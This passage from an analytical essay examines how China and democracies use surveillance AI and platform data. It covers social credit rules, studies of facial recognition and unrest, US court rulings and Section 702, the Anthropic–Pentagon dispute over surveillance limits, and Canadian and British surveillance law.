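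Almost any financial regulator would want loan records, so the outcome also doesn't show that the state can get any data it likes. Officials in the United States, Britain and Australia have raised similar concerns about services like Huabei, and Singapore's industry code already covers the sharing of credit information. China is unusual because its central bank runs the main credit database itself, whereas in the United States private companies keep people's credit files.

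### Whether a unified system could still appear

MERICS expected the authorities to keep connecting the parts of the social credit system. Lin warns that officials could use AI to turn people's online and offline activity into scores that predict what they will do, and that without strict limits, a tool for managing risk could become one for monitoring behaviour. Lin notes that such ratings may affect people's healthcare, loans and access to government programmes even when they seem to leave legal rights intact. Lin also gives a benign example, a platform in Anhui province that combines records to find poor households that qualify for help.

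The most important recent rules are in the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, a set of 23 measures that the party and the State Council issued in March 2025. The rules for individuals are more limited than the myth suggests. Local governments may rate people only to help decide who gets rewards, and the ratings may not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. A penalty that takes away someone's rights needs a basis in law or formal regulations.

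The same document makes data sharing the default and allows withholding only as an exception. It calls for a national platform to act as the main hub and assigns the state planning commission to compile complete credit records. Experts quoted by China's State Council expected the measures to address data silos.

The document's plans for platforms deserve more attention than any citizen score. Officials are to share public credit information with platforms and combine it with the platforms' business data. Platforms are to restrict merchants who break the rules and coordinate penalties with one another. It also adds a blacklist for the internet sector and calls for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and people who publish independently online. If officials applied the joint penalties to those publishers as well as to merchants, a critic could lose their audience on several platforms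 at once. The text does not order this, but a party policy document is enough to authorise a new blacklist.

The 2026 rules mostly concern companies. New rules on removing bad records took effect in April, as CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains. The same month, the State Council announced a framework that combines official and commercial assessments of a firm's credit, partly to help small businesses get loans, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). LexisNexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) describes the aim as a gradually unified evaluation system, so businesses are going to get something like a single rating. It would affect some individuals too, because a blacklisted company's legal representative can share its punishment.

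Of the records kept on ordinary people, loan records are the closest to being combined in a single file. In December 2025 the central bank announced that it would hide overdue payments of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) dating from the previous six years if the borrower repaid them by the end of March 2026. According to a notice from HSBC China, nobody had to apply and the type of lender made no difference. The policy helped many people who had fallen behind during the pandemic. It also showed that one institution can now change what lenders see about every borrower who meets its criteria, without asking the companies that supplied the records.

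The limits on personal scoring have a weaker legal basis. Officials were circulating a draft social credit law in December 2020, and in March 2025 the leadership was still calling for one to be passed. Until a law exists, the ban on putting private information into personal ratings rests on a policy document that the party can replace at any time. If it did, the government would still have to build the scoring system, but it could punish a particular critic without one by using an identity number, a blacklist and a ticket office that checks the blacklist, all of which the court system already uses.

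## Whether surveillance AI has strengthened the Chinese state

A blacklist works only against people whose names officials already have. Facial recognition can identify others by matching a face in a crowd to an identity record, and Chinese police bought a great deal of it in the 2010s. Economists who studied public contracts for many of these purchases found that police bought more after unrest, and that unrest then flared up less, though how much less is very uncertain. The companies that sold the software also grew.

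### Buying after unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, took 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that uses software to pick events out of the world's news reports. They compared these with 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. By matching suppliers to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, they found 28,023 contracts in which police or other security bodies had bought from one. In August 2018, for example, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. (Cao, Li and Yue later gave their test of censorship software the same title.)

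The study counts unrest events by quarter in each prefecture, which is usually a city and the counties around it. "Unrest" includes demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as boycott threats. Only about 25% of the events were protests and about 45% were threats, so much of this unrest may never have involved a street protest.

The study found that prefectures bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, or 18 more events, led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, when the average prefecture signed 1.7 a quarter. That increase in contracts is about 0.2 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.28. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so a rise of 18 is extreme, and a few prefectures with very frequent unrest account for much of the variation.

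The timing suggests that officials were reacting to unrest. Software purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the following quarter and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. This is rare direct evidence for the argument that AI lets a ruler manage with fewer people, although lower recruitment doesn't necessarily mean a smaller force.

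One weakness is that the study identifies facial-recognition contracts by their supplier. Some suppliers, such as the camera maker Hikvision and a unit of Baidu, also sell other products, so some of the contracts may have been for ordinary equipment.

### Using the weather as a test

It is harder to tell whether buying facial recognition software reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make the software look like a cause of unrest.

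Beraja, Kao and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather to predict unrest. A storm can keep people at home, while a flood can cause hardship that leads them to protest. Officials don't choose the weather, so it raises or lowers unrest for reasons unrelated to how much surveillance a place has bought. The economists took 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted unrest.

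Weather alone was a poor predictor of local unrest, but it became useful when combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. The idea is that when many people around the country are ready to protest, local conditions affect where they do. The best predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

They then tested whether the same weather produced less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition. Suppose the weather on a tense day favours unrest equally in two cities. If it leads to twelve more events in the city with little facial recognition and nine more in the city with a lot, the software may have prevented three events.

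The main estimate can be written as

change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × a) × w,

where w is how strongly the weather favours unrest and a is how far the prefecture's stock of police facial recognition exceeds the average, all in standard deviations. With an average stock, weather at w = 1 raises unrest by 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it raises unrest by only 0.69, which is a quarter less.

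The 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. With all the economists' controls for local income, population and government revenue, the estimate is 28% and the interval is 2% to 54%. Two of the four versions of the estimate narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Facial recognition probably had some effect, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether it was trivial or very large.

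The software also seems to have worked mainly by limiting surges in unrest. In average weather, prefectures with more of the software had almost the same amount of unrest as the others, with all the study's controls included.

Cameras alone did not detectably change the effect of weather on unrest. Where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, the combination cut that effect by about 60%. This fits the idea that footage was of limited use until software could search it. However, places with more of both had more unrest in average weather, probably because they had bought them in response to unrest.

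The economists also checked whether well-run or technically advanced places were simply calmer. If so, facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools should have had the same effect as facial recognition bought by the police. Its estimated effect was about 5% and could easily be due to chance. This supports the police result, but the difference between the two estimates is uncertain. If the estimates are independent, the difference is about one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about two.

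Police could also have used other methods. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how the party tightened its control of civil society, the media and the internet between 2012 and 2020. The weather study compares prefectures in the same quarter, so it removes the effect of any tightening that was equal across the country. But a prefecture that bought more software may also have put more pressure on local lawyers and campaigners. The economists found that police hiring and local leaders' promotion prospects did not explain their result, but such pressure is harder to measure.

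### Fewer reports and hidden anger

China censors its press, so news reports are an imperfect record of unrest there. Beraja, Kao and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the researchers' counts of unrest closely match those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. These are good reasons to think censorship did not create the link between unrest and purchases.

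A fall in reported unrest is harder to interpret. If 100 groups want to protest and facial recognition frightens off 25 of them, reported protests fall by a quarter but just as many groups are angry. The police may regard that as a success, but it could leave the central government less informed. Some scholars think Beijing learns from reports of local unrest which local officials are governing badly.

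Surveillance may also create resentment that event counts do not pick up until much later. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) studied this with two survey experiments on more than 2,000 people. In its framework, people weigh the risks of surveillance against its benefits, and their reaction depends on how intrusive it is and whether they know that the state intends to control them. If that is right, facial recognition presented to the public as protection against thieves could keep its support until people see police use it on protesters.

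The contracts in the study end in 2019, and all this equipment did not prevent the lockdown protests of 2022.

### How police contracts help companies grow

Many of China's surveillance companies are private, because the state needed entrepreneurs to build the industry. *Securing Authoritarian Capitalism in the Digital Age* (2022) argues that an autocracy that wants modern surveillance must either rely on foreign suppliers or let private business into a strategic industry. China let private companies in, and they adapted foreign technology. By the late 2000s the largest of them dominated public contracts and export markets.

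A police contract can give a facial-recognition company footage as well as money. Developers train facial-recognition software on many pictures of the same faces from different angles, and street cameras produce enormous numbers of these pictures. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this footage helps companies make products for private customers. They could not see what each company received, so they used cameras as a proxy, calling a contract data-rich if the local authorities had already bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median prefecture. They counted cameras per resident because software learns more from repeated footage of the same people.

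The companies that won data-rich contracts were already older and better funded, so comparing their output directly with other companies' would be misleading. The study therefore uses a triple-differences comparison. It measures how each company's output changed after its first police contract, subtracts changes that affected the whole industry at the time, and compares the remaining change for data-rich and data-poor contracts. Comparing the two types of contract removes the benefits that any police contract brings, such as prestige.

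| Extra software products three years after a first police contract | Data-poor contract | Data-rich contract | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For private customers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| For government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 (1.7 to 4.2) |

The 1.9 extra commercial products amount to about 20% of what these companies had made before their contracts. The two groups' output had followed similar paths until then, which makes it more plausible that the contracts caused the difference. The difference also remained when the economists controlled for the contract's value, the tasks it described and the area's wealth, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai.

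Firms got most of the commercial gain from any police contract, even one in an area with few cameras. The additional footage from areas with more cameras accounts for only about a quarter of the 7.7 products, although the other contracts probably supplied some footage too. The product counts are also rough, because the software the economists trained to sort products by intended customer was typically 72% accurate.

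Police footage can help a company sell software to shops, because a program that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can, with some changes, follow a shopper around a store. The company can use the footage to improve the program, sell it to retailers and spend the profits on a better version for the police. Such a company does better when the state watches more people, so it has a reason to want more cameras on the streets.

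*AI-tocracy* studies the same industry but focuses on contracts that police signed after a quarter with above-median unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that companies winning such a contract released about ten more products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Around five of these were for private customers. The companies also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, when only about 1% of companies with such contracts exported at all.

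Police contracts signed when there was less protest raised companies' commercial output by a similar or slightly smaller amount. The advantage of police work over other government work is less certain. In the same areas with unrest, a police contract led to about five more commercial products than a contract with another public body, such as a school or hospital. After the economists adjusted for company and contract size, the difference fell to two products and could have been due to chance. They think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, because police work helps companies partly through larger contracts.

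Beraja, Kao and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. They have evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest and that police contracts lead to more software. For the cycle to continue, the new software must also help the police prevent unrest better than the old software did. The study does not test this, and some new software, such as a better program for counting shoppers, may not help the police at all.

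### Whether companies keep the footage

Police contracts may forbid companies to reuse the data they handle. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a working paper in the European Corporate Governance Institute's law series, examines some of these contracts. One required the facial-recognition company Yitu to give a railway police bureau the source code, documents and development tools it made for the job, without keeping copies. Yitu also had to return all the data and delete it from its own systems. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for the Sichuan provincial government has similar terms, with a penalty of 30% of the contract's value for breaking them.

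Cheng and Lim think companies improve mainly because the state pays them to solve hard problems. A district in Shanghai, for example, asked for servers that could analyse 96 video streams at once and make 160 face comparisons a second. Software that meets such requirements could attract private customers even if its maker kept no footage. Companies can also train their software on public datasets, data they already own or artificial faces.

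The contracts are good evidence of legal limits, but weaker evidence of what companies do. Yitu's duty to delete data from its systems suggests that it had the data there. Before deleting the footage, the company could have used it to improve its general software as well as the version it made for the police. Whether Yitu could keep that improvement depends on what counts as material made for the job. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman allow for this, because their theory works equally well if companies reuse the trained software rather than the footage.

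The two contracts are also a very small sample, and Huawei's was for cloud services, not facial recognition. Cheng and Lim support their case with interviews, including one with a manager at a leading AI company, who had an obvious reason to deny misusing police data. They acknowledge that undisclosed sharing may occur. They were also trying to explain a rise in patents, whereas the economists counted registered software products.

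Their explanation accounts well for the gains that came with any police contract, but less well for the additional gains in areas with many cameras, unless police there also set harder tasks. That is quite possible, since following people across 1,000 cameras is harder than following them across 50. The economists tried to rule this out by comparing the wording of contracts, but wording is a crude measure of technical difficulty.

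Which explanation is right matters a great deal to the people in the footage but less to the balance of power, because the state's demand for surveillance helps the industry grow in either case. The industry can also influence the state. According to Cheng and Lim, the facial-recognition company SenseTime was chosen to represent its field in setting national AI standards.

### Detaining opponents instead of paying for welfare

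Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes a ruler who can keep order by detaining committed opponents or by spending enough on everyone to keep moderates content. If he does not know who the opponents are, he has to rely more on spending.

Suppose a county of 500,000 people has 200 committed opponents. Increasing every resident's benefits by 20 yuan would cost 10 million yuan. If the police knew who the opponents were, they could watch and detain all 200 for 2 million yuan, or 10,000 yuan each. Xu's theory predicts that better surveillance will lead to more detentions and less generous welfare.

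Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield, a police surveillance project introduced in stages in different places. The first stage linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and monitored online forums. If someone on a watch list bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop them from travelling.

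About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and the other 280 or so finished later. Counties in the early group then increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6% more than the rest. Xu treats these two figures, which come from different statistical methods, as lower and upper bounds. Welfare spending in the early group grew by about 31 million yuan less per county (95% interval 8 million to 54 million). Spending on agriculture also grew more slowly, while spending on education showed no clear change.

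The next stage added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Recorded political detentions there rose by about 0.1 per county a year, compared with an average of 0.13. Estimates that exclude Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang range from 0.04 to 0.11. The increase is proportionally large but amounts to only about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot areas. The true number may be higher, because the human rights groups that compile the records do not hear of every case.

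The number of hospital beds grew about 2% more slowly in the pilot counties than elsewhere, and grain output about 5% more slowly. Xu reads both as signs of lower public spending. But grain output is a poor measure of welfare, and it could also have lagged because the pilot counties were turning farmland into suburbs. The numbers of school pupils and welfare centres showed no clear difference.

Xu's results are about surveillance in general more than AI. The spending data end in 2007, before police had much facial recognition, and the detention data end in 2017. By then the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests this may be because the police had already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or because people had learned to hide. The second explanation would fit Yang's argument that repression worsens a state's information.

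Xu also found more detentions where police installed cameras, whereas the weather study found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Both findings can be true, because police can use cameras to catch an activist after a protest without deterring later protests.

### From local order to entrenched power

This evidence moderately supports the claim that surveillance AI helped Chinese police contain local unrest, but gives much less support to the claim that it entrenched the country's leaders. To show entrenchment, a study would have to find that the leaders had become harder to remove. Beraja, Kao and colleagues excluded the few events that GDELT recorded as national, which are the ones most likely to threaten the leadership. They also caution that their findings do not mean China's stability depends mainly on AI.

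A modest local effect could still matter nationally. Suppose that in a crisis each of 30 large cities has a 40% chance of mass protests, and the leadership is in danger only if at least 15 cities have them at once. If the cities are independent, the risk to the leadership is about 17.5%. If facial recognition cuts each city's chance of protests by a quarter, to 30%, the risk falls to 1.7%. If it cuts each city's chance by only 2%, to 39.2%, which is the low end of the weather study's estimate, the risk is still about 15%.

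Cities are not independent, because a protest in one may prompt protests in others. If all 30 cities rose or stayed quiet together, cutting the chance of an uprising by a quarter would reduce the danger only from 40% to 30%. Facial recognition therefore probably protects a leadership best against scattered local grievances and least against a grievance the whole country shares.

The evidence on platform data is weaker still. In both economic studies, the state gave companies footage from its own cameras, so no platform was in a position to refuse access. The hotel and internet café scanners in Xu's study are closer to compelled access, because they gave police records of private businesses' customers. But Xu measures the effect of the whole system and cannot isolate the effect of those records. To learn whether platform data strengthens the state, researchers would need to compare places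 where police obtained it with places where they did not. They can't identify those places from procurement contracts, because a government that compels a company to hand over data doesn't need to buy it.

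## Whether law and oversight restrain state access in democracies

Chinese police approve their own demands for platform data, and nobody outside the state can count those demands. In a democracy, officials may have to persuade a judge first, the company can fight them in court, and journalists can report what happened. These checks should make the same data, such as a log of someone's trips, less dangerous in official hands, but how much less depends on how officials get it. An American agency can use a court order, a secret intelligence programme or a payment to a data broker, and only the court order requires a judge to review the individual case.

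### Court orders for phone location

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, which a judge should issue only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For decades this rule hardly covered records held by companies, because under the third-party doctrine, someone who gave information to a bank or phone company could no longer expect it to stay private. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of which cell towers a person's phone had used.

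The U.S. Supreme Court extended that exception in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police had used a geofence warrant, which names a place and a time instead of a suspect. Google had to provide anonymised locations for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers narrowed the list, asked for two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and then got the names of three users. Prosecutors charged one of them, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery.

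The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had given up any claim to privacy by letting Google record it. The Court rejected both arguments. Google's records placed a phone to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes, and they let police look back at the movements of people who were not suspects at the time. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–3 and notes that the decision does not ban police from getting location histories.

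Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Crocker and Lynch (2026) interpret the ruling as protecting location data that reveals someone's physical movements (*Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*). On that reading, it would probably also protect records of a year of someone's taxi trips.

Chatrie's case also shows that a judge's approval may do little to protect against unlawful searches. A magistrate signed the warrant. The trial judge later found that it plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

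Google had largely ended these requests before the Supreme Court ruled. It received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. In December 2023 it announced it would keep location histories on users' phones, where it could not search them. Other companies, including ride-hailing services, still hold such records centrally.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make US communications and cloud companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approves the programme's rules once a year, but no judge approves individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on anoni.net, reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

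When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message as well. The FBI can then search what they have collected for an American's name or email address without a warrant. If a student in Ohio emails a target in Berlin, the FBI would need a warrant to get the email from the student's provider, but only internal approval to find it in the Section 702 database. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, argues that the government has used the law to evade privacy protections and spy on Americans.

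The FBI has misused these searches in politically sensitive ways. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The FBI then tightened its rules, and in 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law. The FBI reported that its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They rose to 7,413 in 2025, an increase of about a third, which the intelligence agencies called slight in their annual report.

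This decline is some of the best numerical evidence that oversight can restrain an agency. But the officials who approve the searches still answer to the FBI's director. In January 2025 President Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the outside bodies that reviewed the programme, which left it without enough members to function fully. AI could also make the number of searches less informative, because a search would count once whether an agent read three emails afterwards or a language model summarised 10,000.

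The authority for Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after members of both parties helped defeat a temporary extension (Tucker (2026), in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*). Collection has continued because the law allows it, and requires companies to comply, until the court's latest annual approval expires. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that favours reform, calculates that the approval will expire on 17 March 2027.

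In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), its supporters want to do so through the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority that would probably reform the programme takes office. The EFF and more than 25 other groups oppose this and want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. At the start of December, Congress had not settled the dispute and the authority was still lapsed. A warrant requirement would not protect the student's friend in Berlin, because it would cover only Americans.

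### Buying data

When an agency buys data from a broker, no judge reviews the purchase. The agency's own lawyers decide whether it is legal, and an inspector general or a congressional committee may examine it later if they hear of it. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that immigration officers, border officers and the Secret Service had used purchased phone location data without following the department's privacy rules.

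*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned data that police had made companies hand over. An agency can argue that buying data available to any advertiser is not a search. *Chatrie* makes that argument harder to defend, because the Court relied heavily on what location data reveals. Still, agencies can keep buying until a court or Congress stops them. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not. Montana restricted purchases by its own state and local agencies in 2025.

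Brokers' data covers only phones whose apps pass on their location, and it usually comes without names, so police who want one suspect's complete record still have reason to get a warrant. Buying data works better for an agency that wants to look at many people and does not yet know which of them are relevant.

### Joining federal databases

Officials need other records to put names to such data. In the banned-rallies example, the interior ministry could not identify ride-hailing passengers without a residents' register that another ministry held. The United States has been removing such barriers between agencies. An executive order of 20 March 2025 told agencies to give officials designated by the president access to all unclassified records, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated aim was to find waste and fraud.

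The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from sharing a person's records without consent, but it has many exceptions, including "routine uses" that the agency itself announces. Unions, states and campaign groups have sued over several transfers, and the courts have given them only partial protection.

The largest case is about Social Security records, which cover almost everyone in the country. A Maryland judge barred staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, from seeing records that identified people. The Supreme Court lifted the ban in June 2025 while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the Maryland court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a group that hoped to find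 evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in some states. The agency had not found evidence that the group received any records, but the incident shows how easily access granted to find fraud could serve a political purpose.

US immigration officers asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people in 2025 and received about 47,000. In November 2025 a judge in Washington found that sharing the addresses broke the law on taxpayer confidentiality and halted further transfers under the policy. In February 2026 the appeals court in Washington, ruling in a separate case, declined to block the data-sharing agreement between the two agencies. A judge in San Francisco at first stopped immigration officers from using data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but in December 2025 allowed them to have basic details such as addresses.

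Litigation has therefore slowed and narrowed the transfers. It has also forced the government to disclose publicly what its staff had done, which Chinese citizens cannot expect their courts to do. But the tax ruling came months after the tax authority had handed over the addresses, and a judge who orders an agency to delete data has to trust the agency to find every copy.

### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

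AI companies can also decide whether to help an agency analyse data it already has. Anthropic's refusal to allow some uses of Claude led to the clearest conflict so far between an AI company and a democratic government. The main public record of that conflict is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It did not object to foreign intelligence analysis or offensive cyber operations, which its terms already allowed.

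Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the current rules. The wording of the contract mattered because, if an agency can lawfully buy data on the movements of millions of people, a contract that allows every lawful use may also allow it to use a model to piece together their lives. Anthropic also said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

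The department said elected leaders and their appointees should make these decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to the restrictions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

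At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

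OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but does not let OpenAI's systems independently control autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human decision. On 2 March the company added wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

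OpenAI says its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. It runs the model on cloud servers with its own safety software and involves staff with security clearance. The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had only a contract to rely on. The Intercept (2026) objects that outsiders have no proof that OpenAI's limits work, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* casts doubt on whether the agreement prevents mass domestic surveillance. The 2 March wording addresses part of the criticism by naming purchased data. But it forbids only "deliberate" tracking, so a dispute could arise over a search of foreigners' records that also returns records on thousands of Americans.

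Two laws allow supply chain designations, and Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's use of each in a different court. It won the California case on 27 August. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising official views, and had denied it a fair process. Anthropic had shown that it could not reach or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Michael had still written "I think we are very close here" to Amodei about a possible contract.

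In Washington, Anthropic lost two to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, while the third called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

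The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

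### Whether a supplier's refusal is a reliable check

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A government needs only one capable company to agree. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. The companies' decisions are not independent, and Anthropic's treatment probably makes the others less likely to refuse. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's summary of the Washington case, the company presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

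The refusal still had some effect. It made a private negotiation public, and OpenAI added its wording on purchased data a few days later. The government also wanted Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity and continued to talk to the company about it, which left Anthropic with some bargaining power that a weaker company would not have had.

Relying on suppliers also raises a democratic objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Voters did not choose Amodei, and another executive could use the same power to block a justified operation or demand a higher price. Congress could settle much of the argument by deciding whether agencies may use AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. A law would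 apply to every supplier and to models that agencies run themselves.

### Chatbot conversations

AI companies also hold data that governments want. A chatbot's maker keeps the same kind of central record as a platform, although the chatbot connects a person to software rather than to other people. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups. Participants noted that people may tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. The company may keep the prompts, the whole conversation and what its system has inferred about the user. An AI agent may also have access to someone's email, workplace messages, screenshots and passwords.

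A search for "divorce lawyer" shows that someone is interested in divorce. In a conversation with a chatbot, the same person may explain their reasons, what they plan to tell their spouse and where they have put their savings. Yang's argument that people hide their opinions from the state may apply less to chatbots, at least while users feel that nobody is watching. Users will probably become more careful if they learn that police read the conversations.

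Judging by the published figures, governments have so far asked for fairly little of this data. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users by the end of that year, so fewer than one in two million had their information disclosed. Uber received thousands of requests from American authorities alone in 2023. OpenAI's figures are now two years old, and the number of ChatGPT users has grown a great deal since.

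Counting requests would also miss a change in the type of request. Instead of requesting a known suspect's records, investigators can ask a company who entered a particular prompt. In a US child abuse case that became public in 2025, a suspect had told an undercover officer about some of their ChatGPT prompts, and the government asked OpenAI to identify the account used to enter them. Abdalla considers that request properly limited. A demand to name everyone who had asked how to treat tear gas exposure would also count as one request, but it could identify thousands of protesters.

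Companies can reduce the risk by keeping less data. A government cannot compel a company to disclose conversations that no longer exist or that the company cannot link to a person. But companies want to keep conversations to personalise their products and detect misuse. Anthropic used logs to find state surveillance operations, and those logs also record what users asked Claude to do.

### Canada, Britain and the European Union

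Canada may soon bring AI services under its surveillance law. Bill C-22, which a Senate committee began examining in early November 2026, would let a minister issue orders to any "electronic service provider". The term covers anyone who offers a service in Canada that creates, stores, processes or transmits information electronically, so it plainly includes chatbot providers. *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) reports that the public safety minister called the term "deliberately broad". Officials admitted that no comparable country they had examined used such broad language.

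The bill would also create a court order for subscriber information that could apply to any service provider, and senators discussed whether that might include daycare centres. The minister said the main targets were phone, satellite and social media companies. He said the government had no immediate plans to go further, but he wanted it to be able to as technology develops. A narrower definition would offer more protection than his assurance, because future ministers could decide differently.

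Britain has gone further by requiring a company to weaken its own security. In January 2025 the government secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted iCloud backups accessible, including those of users abroad. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister issues such an order, a senior judge acting as a judicial commissioner must approve it, and the company may not reveal it. The Washington Post reported the order in February. Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption option from Britain instead of building a way in, and appealed to a tribunal, which refused to keep the case's existence secret.

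The Trump administration also objected, and in August 2025 its intelligence director said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users. Press exposure and pressure from a more powerful government seem to have narrowed the demand after judicial approval had failed to do so. Neither would much help a small company without American backing.

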